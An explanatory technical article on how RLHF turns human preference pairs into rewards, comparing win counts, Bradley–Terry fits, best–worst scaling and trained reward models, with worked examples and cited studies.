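# Turning human preference pairs into a reward: win counts, reward models and reward-model ensembles

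## What is a preference pair, and why is it turned into a number?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it after training the model to predict the next word over a very large body of text and then to imitate example answers that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning). A judgment usually has the form "this answer is better than that one", but most of the training methods that use judgments need a number for each answer. There are several ways to convert judgments into numbers, and they do not always rank the answers the same way.

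The text that a user sends is the *prompt*, and the model's answer is the *response*. Since a model can answer one prompt in many ways, we can treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The model in training, viewed this way, is the *policy*, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### From a prompt to a stored label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several language models. In the prompt, a user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that such positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person judging the answers, called the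 *annotator*, prefers GPT-4's. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording this preference together make a *preference pair*. The preferred response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*.

PRISM compares responses from different models. A developer training a particular model more often samples both responses from that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this process, in which the fine-tuned model answers each prompt twice and an annotator picks the better answer.

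Projects collect preferences in different ways. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, people picked the best of four responses. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yielded a pair for every two responses, or 6 to 36 pairs in total. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how strong their preference is. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of early Claude models, whose annotators used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers normally reduce even these ratings to chosen and rejected before training.

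Ties need their own rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of short video clips. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that the annotator could not compare.

The annotator can also be an *AI judge*, a language model that the developer prompts to compare two responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested this on three text-generation tasks and found that, in head-to-head comparisons, people preferred policies trained on AI labels about as often as policies trained on human labels. Three tasks are limited evidence that the two kinds of label work equally well in general. The paper also found that training on AI labels still worked when the judge was the same size as the policy. In some domains, a program can label the pairs. Lambert gives the examples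 of a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and of two responses where only one obeys an instruction to write in lowercase.

Human labels are noisy. Annotators on the InstructGPT training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. So a different annotator might have given the opposite label for more than a quarter of the pairs.

### Why annotators compare and do not score

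Comparing two responses has advantages over asking an annotator to write the ideal answer or to give each response a mark out of ten. Writing is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct text to write. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to produce a good one. Marks can vary because some annotators are stricter than others, and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

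The best direct test among these sources, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), predates RLHF for language models. The researchers ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate numbers, such as the distance between two cities, or to judge which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both groups. For city distances, 46% of the comparisons derived from estimates were wrong, barely better than guessing, against 17% of the direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%.

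This is a little surprising, because scores also give the order, so they should hold at least as much information. The likely explanation, from Shah and colleagues, is that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one.

It is less clear how much of this applies to judging a chatbot's answers. The two most similar tasks were rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results. Neither has a right answer, so the researchers measured how often people contradicted each other, and the gap was much smaller. For taglines, the rate was 29% with comparisons and 31% with scores, and for relevance it was 22% and 27%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks (a median of 251 seconds against 342 for the taglines). But a single comparison yields only one bit, whereas a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. In the paper's theoretical analysis, comparisons give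 the better final estimate only when their noise is low enough to make up for carrying less information.

### What a comparison leaves out

A label does not record how much better the chosen response was. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with three prompts. Model A wins on one by correcting a dangerous medical error, and model B wins on the other two with slightly better style. B has more wins, but A is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2. They prove that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer, because the comparisons do not determine how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

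Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the improvement. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the annotators reported that each one took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. That would be a small increase, but the estimate is anecdotal. The annotators also never paid the amounts they stated. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann (2025) tries to infer the strength of a preference from signs such as response time and agreement between annotators, but warns that these are often noisy and confounded.

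*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the label also omits the reason for the choice. The annotator in the South African example may have chosen the second answer because it was correct, longer, or advised checking. The stored pair is the same in each case, so a model trained on it could learn to favor any of these qualities. Written critiques would supply the reason, but they are harder to collect, and according to Lambert, developers do not use them much.

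### Where training needs a score

The number is used mainly as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes a response, receives a reward, and shifts its probabilities towards responses that received higher rewards. This training requires a very large number of rewards. One reinforcement-learning run for mathematics, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, or about 9.2 million responses in a single pass. No team of annotators could judge them all as they appear. The usual solution is a *reward model*, a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, likens it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a game that awards points, except that developers have to train the reward model on people's preferences.

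Scores are also useful without training the policy further. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates $n$ responses to one prompt, a reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This requires generating $n$ responses for every one the user sees. Developers can also use scores to build new preference pairs, taking a high-scoring response as chosen and a low-scoring one as rejected. Pairs are built this way from the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset.

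Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the policy on the pairs themselves and needs no separate score for each response.

### The objective, and what beta means

If training simply maximised the reward, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response to each prompt every time. That would be acceptable if the scores were perfect. They are estimates, and they are most reliable for responses like those that annotators compared. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues the objective is

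$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model would rarely produce. The divergence multiplied by $\beta$ is called the *KL penalty*.

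This problem has an exact solution. For any one prompt the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^{*}$. The optimal policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, since $Z(x)$ absorbs it. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply for a real language model (it is a sum over all possible responses), which is why training has to approach the optimum step by step.

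Suppose the starting model answers "Zuma" 80% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 20%, and the reward for "Ramaphosa" is 2 points higher. The optimal policy answers "Ramaphosa" 65% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the policy follows the reward more closely.

Papers define $\beta$ differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the divergence by $\beta^{-1}$, so its optimum contains $\exp(\beta r)$ and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Under that convention, $\beta = 0.5$ would give Ramaphosa only 40% in the same example. Liu and colleagues write $\tau$ for Rafailov's $\beta$. From here on, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting model.

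### Scoring responses against their own group

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that appears often in later work. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

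where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 3, 3 and 5 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive $A_i$ (the *advantage*) and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a probability much further than a set ratio in one update. An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024); GRPO uses the group mean and saves that cost. The original version adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, with $\beta = 0.04$ in the mathematics run. Some later versions drop it, among them *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from a rule-based checker,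 and the formula for $\pi^{*}$ does not describe what such a run is aiming at.

### Three ways to get the number

The simplest way to turn preference pairs into a number is to count wins and losses. A response that won three comparisons and lost one has *net wins* of 2, and this needs no model of how people choose. Another way is to fit a score to each compared response, so that the differences between scores best predict which response won each comparison. Unlike a plain count, the fit can account for how strong the competing responses were. The third option is to train a reward model, which takes the text of the prompt and response as input and can therefore score any response, including ones that were never compared.

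The ability to score new responses matters most in reinforcement learning. Halpern and colleagues stress that annotators compare only a sparse sample of the possible responses, and a method such as GRPO generates a new group at every step. Win counts and fitted scores can't rate a new response until a person or an AI judge has compared it with others.

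## What does counting wins minus losses measure, and where does it fail?

Suppose annotators have compared several responses to one prompt, and one of these responses won $w$ times and lost $l$ times. Its net wins are $d = w - l$. Its win rate is $w/n$, where $n = w + l$ is its number of comparisons. Substituting $l = n - w$ gives

$$d = 2w - n.$$

If every response has the same number of comparisons, net wins and win rate rank the responses identically, because both rise with the number of wins. For example, with ten comparisons each, a response that wins seven has 4 net wins and a 70% win rate, and a response that wins six has 2 net wins and a 60% win rate.

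Net wins and win rate can disagree when $n$ varies. A 3–0 record gives net wins of 3 and a win rate of 100%, while 12–6 gives 6 and 67%. Net wins therefore favour good responses that annotators happened to see often and penalise bad ones seen often. Dividing by $n$ removes that effect, but a response that wins its only comparison by luck then gets a perfect score.

The meaning of a response's win rate depends on its opponents. If the developer draws them at random from a pool of responses, the win rate estimates the chance of beating a random member of that pool, which is a version of what voting theory calls the Borda score. Neither the win rate nor wins minus losses takes account of who the opponents were, so a response that mostly met weak ones will have a high win rate for that reason alone.

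### The Bradley–Terry model for a fixed list

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response $i$ on a fixed list a score $s_i$, and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so we can set one score to zero.

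Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of times they met. Treating the comparisons as independent, the log-likelihood of the labels is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log p_{ij}.$$

Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make this as large as possible. A small increase in $s_i$ raises the log-likelihood at rate $1 - p_{ij}$ for each win over $j$, and lowers it at rate $p_{ij}$ for each loss to $j$. Adding these up gives

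$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j} \big[ w_{ij}(1 - p_{ij}) - w_{ji}\,p_{ij} \big] = \underbrace{\sum_{j} w_{ij}}_{\text{observed wins}} - \underbrace{\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,p_{ij}}_{\text{expected wins}}.$$

The derivative is zero at the maximum, so each response's observed wins equal the number of wins the fitted model predicts for it against the opponents it met. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced the model in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry.

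Now suppose every pair met the same number of times, $m$, as in a balanced round robin. Response $i$'s expected wins are then $m$ times the sum of its chances of beating each of the others. If $s_i > s_k$, then $i$ has a better chance than $k$ against every third response, and a better than even chance against $k$ itself. So $i$ has more expected wins and, by the identity, more observed wins. The fitted scores and the win counts therefore give the same order, provided the fit is finite. This is true even if the model describes annotators badly, because the identity comes from the fitting procedure.

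### An unbalanced case

Most preference datasets don't compare every pair of responses equally often. For example, four responses might get 40 comparisons in which A beats D 9–1, B and C split 5–5, and C beats D 19–1. Nobody compares A with B or C, or B with D.

| Response | Record | Net wins | Win rate | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9–1 | +8 | 90% | 2.20 |
| B | 5–5 | 0 | 50% | 2.94 |
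| C | 24–6 | +18 | 80% | 2.94 |
| D | 2–28 | −26 | 7% | 0 |

The comparisons form a chain (A–D–C–B) with no loops, so the model can match the results of each pair exactly, and the fit is easy to do by hand. A beat D at odds of 9 to 1, so A leads D by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. C beat D at odds of 19 to 1, so C leads D by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. B and C are level. The predicted odds of B beating A are therefore 19 to 9, a 68% chance.

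Net wins rank A well above B. The fit ranks B higher because all of A's wins came against the weakest response, while B drew with a response that did even better than A against that opponent.

This doesn't establish that B is better. The gap depends on A losing one of ten comparisons with D and C losing one of twenty. If C had lost one more, its record against D would have been 18–2, and the model would have rated A and B equal. A rough 95% interval for B's chance of beating A runs from 8% to 98%. The prediction also assumes that A's and C's results against D, together with B's even record against C, tell us how A and B would compare, although they were never compared directly. But net wins of +8 and 0 are no better as evidence that A is better, because they ignore who the opponents were.

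The usual way to compute the fit shows how it corrects for opponents. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, writes the strength of a response as $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$ (a number here, and no relation to the policy $\pi$) and gives Zermelo's update rule:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

If all the strengths start at 1, the first round sets each response's strength to twice its win rate. Later rounds give more credit for wins over strong opponents and less for wins over weak ones. In the example, A is at 1.8 and B at 1.0 after the first round, and B overtakes A in the sixth.

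Zermelo's rule can be slow. On synthetic data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it took about 1,270 rounds on average, while Newman's rearrangement of the same equation took 12. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that the faster rule needs to update the strengths one after another, because updating them all at once can fail to converge. For a few hundred responses, computing time is little reason to prefer counting.

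Other work on paired comparisons also favours the Bradley–Terry fit when the design is uneven. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that vote counts are difficult to use when some pairs are never compared or when different observers judge different pairs. *Paired comparisons analysis* checks ranking methods for general tournaments against a list of formal properties and places the Bradley–Terry fit among the best performers. Generalised row sum, a lesser-known method, also does well, so adjusting for opponents does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

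### Small samples, ties and margins

Even with fair opponents, a count is unreliable when it includes only a few comparisons. A response that wins 60% of the time in the long run has a 32% chance of finishing five comparisons with more losses than wins. That chance is still 15% after 25 comparisons and falls to 2% after about 100.

Preference datasets for language models often have far fewer than that. Many have one pair per prompt, so every chosen response scores +1 and every rejected response scores −1. If one annotator ranks four responses, the scores are +3, +1, −1 and −3. These scores repeat the ranking with equal gaps, however close or far apart the responses were in quality.

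The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If $t$ of the $n$ comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win for both sides, then $d = 2(w + t/2) - n$, so net wins and win rate still rank responses the same way when $n is equal. If the win rate counts only outright wins, the two rankings can differ. For example, a response with five wins and five losses has a win rate of 50% and net wins of 0, while one with four wins, no losses and six ties has a win rate of 40% and net wins of +4.

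A more careful treatment puts ties into the probability model. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes two versions. In Rao and Kupper's, a judge estimates the difference between two items with some error and declares a tie if the estimate falls below a threshold. In Davidson's, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the ratio

$$\pi_i : \pi_j : \theta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j},$$

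where $\theta$ sets how common ties are. With $\theta = 1$, evenly matched responses tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the gap widens. Maximising the likelihood of Davidson's model gives an identity like the earlier one, in which observed wins plus half the observed ties equal their expected value. So in a balanced round robin, counting a tie as half a win gives the same order as Davidson's fit.

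Counts are also a poor guide to how much better one response is than another. Net wins of +8 do not mean twice the quality of +4, and doubling the number of comparisons would roughly double both. Win rates cannot exceed 100%, so they understate differences between the best responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the chance of beating a given opponent from 50% to 59% takes a score increase of about 0.4, but raising it from 90% to 99% takes 2.4. The 2017 guide cites an experiment in which fitted scores were more closely related than vote counts to people's direct ratings of the same items.

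That is some evidence that fitted scores capture margins better, but those margins come from how often annotators agree. If every annotator slightly prefers the same response, it wins every time, and the data look the same as if it were far better.

Neither a count nor a fitted score covers a response outside the list, so new text still needs a reward model.

### Responses that never lose

The fit gives an infinite score to a response that wins all its comparisons, while the count stays finite. If a response wins ten out of ten, its expected wins are below 10 for any finite score, so the derivative is always positive and raising the score always improves the likelihood. A response with a single win and no losses also gets an infinite score, which puts it above one that won 19 out of 20.

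The same failure can affect whole groups. Hunter gives the argument, which goes back to Ford (1957). If group X won every comparison it had with group Y, doubling the strength of everything in X raises the likelihood, so there is no maximum. If the two groups were never compared, the data don't determine how they rank against each other. A finite and unique fit exists exactly when each part contains a response that beat something in the other, however the list is divided in two. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from any response to any other.

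Data often fail this condition. Newman had to drop three of 66 vervet monkeys from a dominance dataset to satisfy it. Language-model preference data usually fail it within a single prompt because of how they are collected. If a prompt has only one pair, the chosen response never loses, and neither does the top response in a single annotator's ranking.

The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a mild assumption that keeps the scores finite. Newman recommends assuming in advance that a response's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In practice this is the same as giving each response two fictitious comparisons with an opponent whose score is fixed at 0, one won and one lost. The condition for the best fit becomes

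$$1 + \sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij} + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-s_i}}.$$

With regularisation, an unbeaten response gets a finite score that grows with the evidence. If it has won all $k$ of its comparisons with average opponents, its score is $\ln(k+1)$. One win gives it a 67% chance of beating another average opponent, and ten wins give it 92%. Every prompt with a single pair gets the same two scores, about +0.53 and −0.53, so regularisation makes the scores usable without adding any information about quality.

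In a balanced round robin, the regularised scores still follow the order of the counts. In the four-response example, B stays ahead of A, but its predicted chance of winning falls from 68% to 57%. C also moves slightly ahead of B, because B has fewer comparisons and the fictitious results pull its score more strongly towards the average. Both changes seem reasonable with so few comparisons, though their size depends on the prior, not on the annotators' choices.

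### When counting is enough

Despite these problems, counting has strong results behind it for balanced data. We can rewrite the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood as

$$\ell(s) = \sum_i W_i\,s_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \log\big(e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}\big),$$

where $W_i$ is response $i$'s total wins. Once we know how often each pair met, the labels enter only through these totals. In statistical terms, the totals are *sufficient*, meaning that under this model the details of who beat whom add nothing. This also applies to the unbalanced example, where the error came from ranking by the totals without looking at the $n_{ij}$.

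Comparison results can be put in a table whose entry for $i$ and $j$ is the outcome of their comparison, and the items can then be ranked by their row sums. For wins and losses, the row sum is the net wins. A classical theorem from the 1960s shows that, in the balanced case, this ranking has the lowest expected loss among all methods that treat the items symmetrically, for every reasonable way of penalising mistakes. The theorem assumes that no pair is missing and that results are independent and follow a particular family of distributions that depend on score differences. The family includes the Bradley–Terry model and measured margins that are normally distributed with equal variance. For distributions outside this family, under some regularity conditions, row sums are no longer sufficient and the ranking loses this optimality.

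Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, drop the assumption about distributions. The probability that one item beats another can be anything, and items may even beat each other in a circle. They define the true score of an item as its average chance of winning against an item drawn uniformly from the list, and they rank by total wins. (They call this the Copeland method, but that name more often refers to a rule based on majority contests.)

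In exchange they assume a random design. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs has $r$ opportunities for a comparison, and each opportunity leads to one with probability $p$, regardless of how good the items are. An item then has about $npr$ comparisons. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between the true scores of the items in places $k$ and $k+1$. If

$$\Delta_k \geq 8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npr}},$$

total wins identify the top $k$ items with probability at least $1 - n^{-14}$. If the factor 8 is replaced by 1/7, then for any method there are win probabilities that satisfy the weaker condition and make it fail at least one time in seven. This lower bound needs at least seven items and enough comparisons that few items go without any.

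So counting is optimal "up to constant factors", but the constants here are large. For 100 responses and a gap of ten percentage points, the guarantee requires roughly 29,500 comparisons per response, while the impossibility result applies only below about nine. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) later brought the two bounds closer together for pairs. The theorem is a good reason to think no other method does fundamentally better in this setting, but it is little help in deciding how many labels to buy.

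Shah and Wainwright also ran simulations of finding the top 125 of 500 items, comparing counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data. Given enough comparisons, counting succeeded in every trial under five models of the data. Spectral MLE succeeded when the data came from the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one, but often failed otherwise, for example when the data mixed two groups of people with opposite preferences.

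Every pair met equally often in these simulations, so an exact Bradley–Terry fit would have produced the same order as the counts. I wouldn't take the result as general evidence against fitting a model.

The failures must therefore come from the way Spectral MLE approximates the fit. Counting also made fewer mistakes than Spectral MLE on three small crowdsourced datasets with known right answers (8 to 16 items, with pairs drawn at random).

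For language-model data, the assumption most likely to fail is that pairs are chosen independently of response quality. If a developer saves annotators' time by pairing strong responses with each other, the counts understate how good those responses are.

### Best–worst scaling

Survey researchers use a form of counting called *best–worst scaling*. They show people a small set of items, usually four, and ask for the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that with four items, these two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, all but the two middle items. An item's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared.

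In sets of four, the best-minus-worst count is exactly a third of the net wins from the implied pairs. The best item beats the other three, the worst loses to the other three, and each middle item has one known win and one known loss, which cancel. The five implied pairs are not independent, though, because they all come from two choices.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) used the method to score how positive 3,207 English terms are. Each term appeared in eight different sets of four, and ten people judged each set, so a term's score came from 80 judgments. The paper cites earlier work in which such counts gave results similar to more sophisticated statistical models. The design helps explain the agreement, because every term appeared equally often and alongside randomly chosen terms.

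The same scoring works with AI judges. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) had three language models pick the best and worst of four historical texts and turned the counts into a score from 0 to 1.

The *maxdiff* model provides the theoretical support for these scores. It assumes that people consider every possible best–worst pair in a set and tend to choose the pair with the largest difference. Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016), in *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling*, found that this model motivates both the normalised counts and an alternative score with a closed formula. The alternative fitted people's combined choices better on several datasets.

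## How does a reward model score responses that nobody has compared?

A reward model computes its score from the text of the prompt and the response, so it can score a response that the policy has just written, though the score may be wrong. Win counts and fitted scores are available only for responses that have already been compared.

### From a language model to a score

A language model converts the text it has read into a list of several thousand numbers, the *hidden state*. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, the model reads the prompt and response together, and the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state at the last token:

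$$r_\theta(x,y) = w^\top h_\theta(x,y) + b.$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the new layer's weights and constant, and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, old and new.

For each preference pair, the model scores the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ with the same parameters. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

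This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood from the fixed-list fit, with a minus sign, except that the scores now come from one function of the text.

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The chosen response scores 0.8 higher, so the model predicts that the annotator prefers it with probability $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. Its derivative is −0.31 with respect to the chosen score and +0.31 with respect to the rejected score, where 0.31 is one minus the predicted probability. Gradient descent therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength.

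If the preferred response led by 4 points, the gradient would be only 0.02, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change it. If the preferred response trailed by 4 points, the gradient would be 0.98. Wrong labels can therefore do a lot of damage, because the gradient is largest where the label contradicts a confident prediction.

### How one pair affects other responses

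The reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so an update based on one pair can change the score of any response. For example, suppose the hidden state has only two entries, and training changes only $w$, with a step size of 1. The first entry is 1 if the response is correct, and the second is 1 if it is long. The chosen response is correct and long, (1, 1), and the rejected one is neither, (0, 0).

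The update adds 0.31 to both weights, which widens the lead from 0.8 to 1.42. A short, correct response to some other prompt also gains 0.31, although no annotator has seen it, and so does a long, wrong one. This pair doesn't show whether length or correctness mattered. Separating the two requires other pairs in which short, correct responses beat long, wrong ones.

Real hidden states do not have entries with such clear meanings, and training normally changes the whole network. But a new response still gets a high score because the network represents it similarly to responses that annotators chose.

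Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace this idea to a 1973 version of the Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on known features of the competitors. Sports analysts use such features to rate a team before it has played. Sun and colleagues also show that reward modelling needs a similar approach because it has too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately. In a typical preference dataset each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses have $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, 130 models had more than 26,000 comparisons each.

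Pairs from the same prompt overlap, which can make a reward model overfit. This happened with InstructGPT when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs from the annotators' rankings into the dataset, so OpenAI instead put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. Most developers also go through the data only once. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helps, since eight of its 18 best reward models were trained with two. The starting model mattered more for some skills. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than reward models ten times larger built on Llama 3.1 70B.

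### The constant that the labels leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If we add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from every response to another, the loss stays the same. More generally, $r_\theta(x,y)$ and $r_\theta(x,y) + c(x)$ fit the labels equally well for any function $c(x)$. The network's scores for each prompt will have some overall level, but the labels don't determine it.

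A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a maths solution therefore doesn't show that the poem is the better response. Scores can also have an odd range, such as −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark for the best reward model trained in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Developers can use these scores to pick the best of ten responses to a prompt, but not to keep every response above a fixed threshold.

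Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem. GRPO's group mean removes $c(x)$, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on it either.

### Is the Bradley–Terry model necessary?

The logistic formula may describe annotators badly, so it is worth asking whether reward models need it. Sun and colleagues begin by showing that the standard method is sound in principle. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response (an *embedding*, such as the hidden state), and that training finds nearly the best fit. As the number of pairs $n$ grows, the predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like

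$$n^{-k/(k+d)},$$

where $k$ is larger for smoother and more regular reward functions. Differences in reward follow from the probabilities, so the method recovers the true reward up to an added constant.

This rate is very slow when $d$ is large. With $k = 2$ and $d = 20$, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as many pairs, and language-model embeddings have thousands of dimensions. The bound approaches zero as the number of pairs grows, but the theorem doesn't explain why reward models work with the amount of data developers have.

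The second argument is that a reward model doesn't need everything the Bradley–Terry model provides. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses, only requires the scores to be in the right order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would work. Sun and colleagues call this *order consistency*. I don't think it is enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy depends on the exponential of the reward. Doubling every reward keeps the order but has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

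A model whose ordering agrees closely with noisy labels has been proved to mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee is useful only if annotators are right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other at a rate that corresponds to only about 84% accuracy, assuming they made independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair.

An alternative is to ignore the pairing and train an ordinary classifier on individual responses, each labeled "chosen" or "rejected". The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. It estimates how likely a response is to win against the responses it is usually compared with, so it is a learned version of the win rate and depends on the opponents in the same way. A practical advantage is that any off-the-shelf classifier will work, including ones based on decision trees.

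Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing "golden" reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, with error rates from 5% to 38%, and the training sets had 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Each trained model then selected the response it rated highest out of 500, and the golden model scored that response.

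The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry training at every dataset size, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley–Terry training did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and most human data probably has more errors than that.

This is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model: their chance of giving the right label was a logistic function of the difference between the golden scores. A wrong assumption about annotators therefore can't explain the result, which probably comes from how the two methods behave with limited, noisy data. All the trained models were small networks or tree ensembles on top of embeddings. The advantage may not carry over to a fully fine-tuned reward model or to reinforcement learning.

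The reward models also improved substantially when the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. Randomly sampled pairs were closer to the first case. Comparing across prompts would also determine $c(x)$, since differences between prompts would enter the loss. However, a person may struggle to say whether a recipe is better than a proof, even though a golden reward model's scores for the two can be compared directly.

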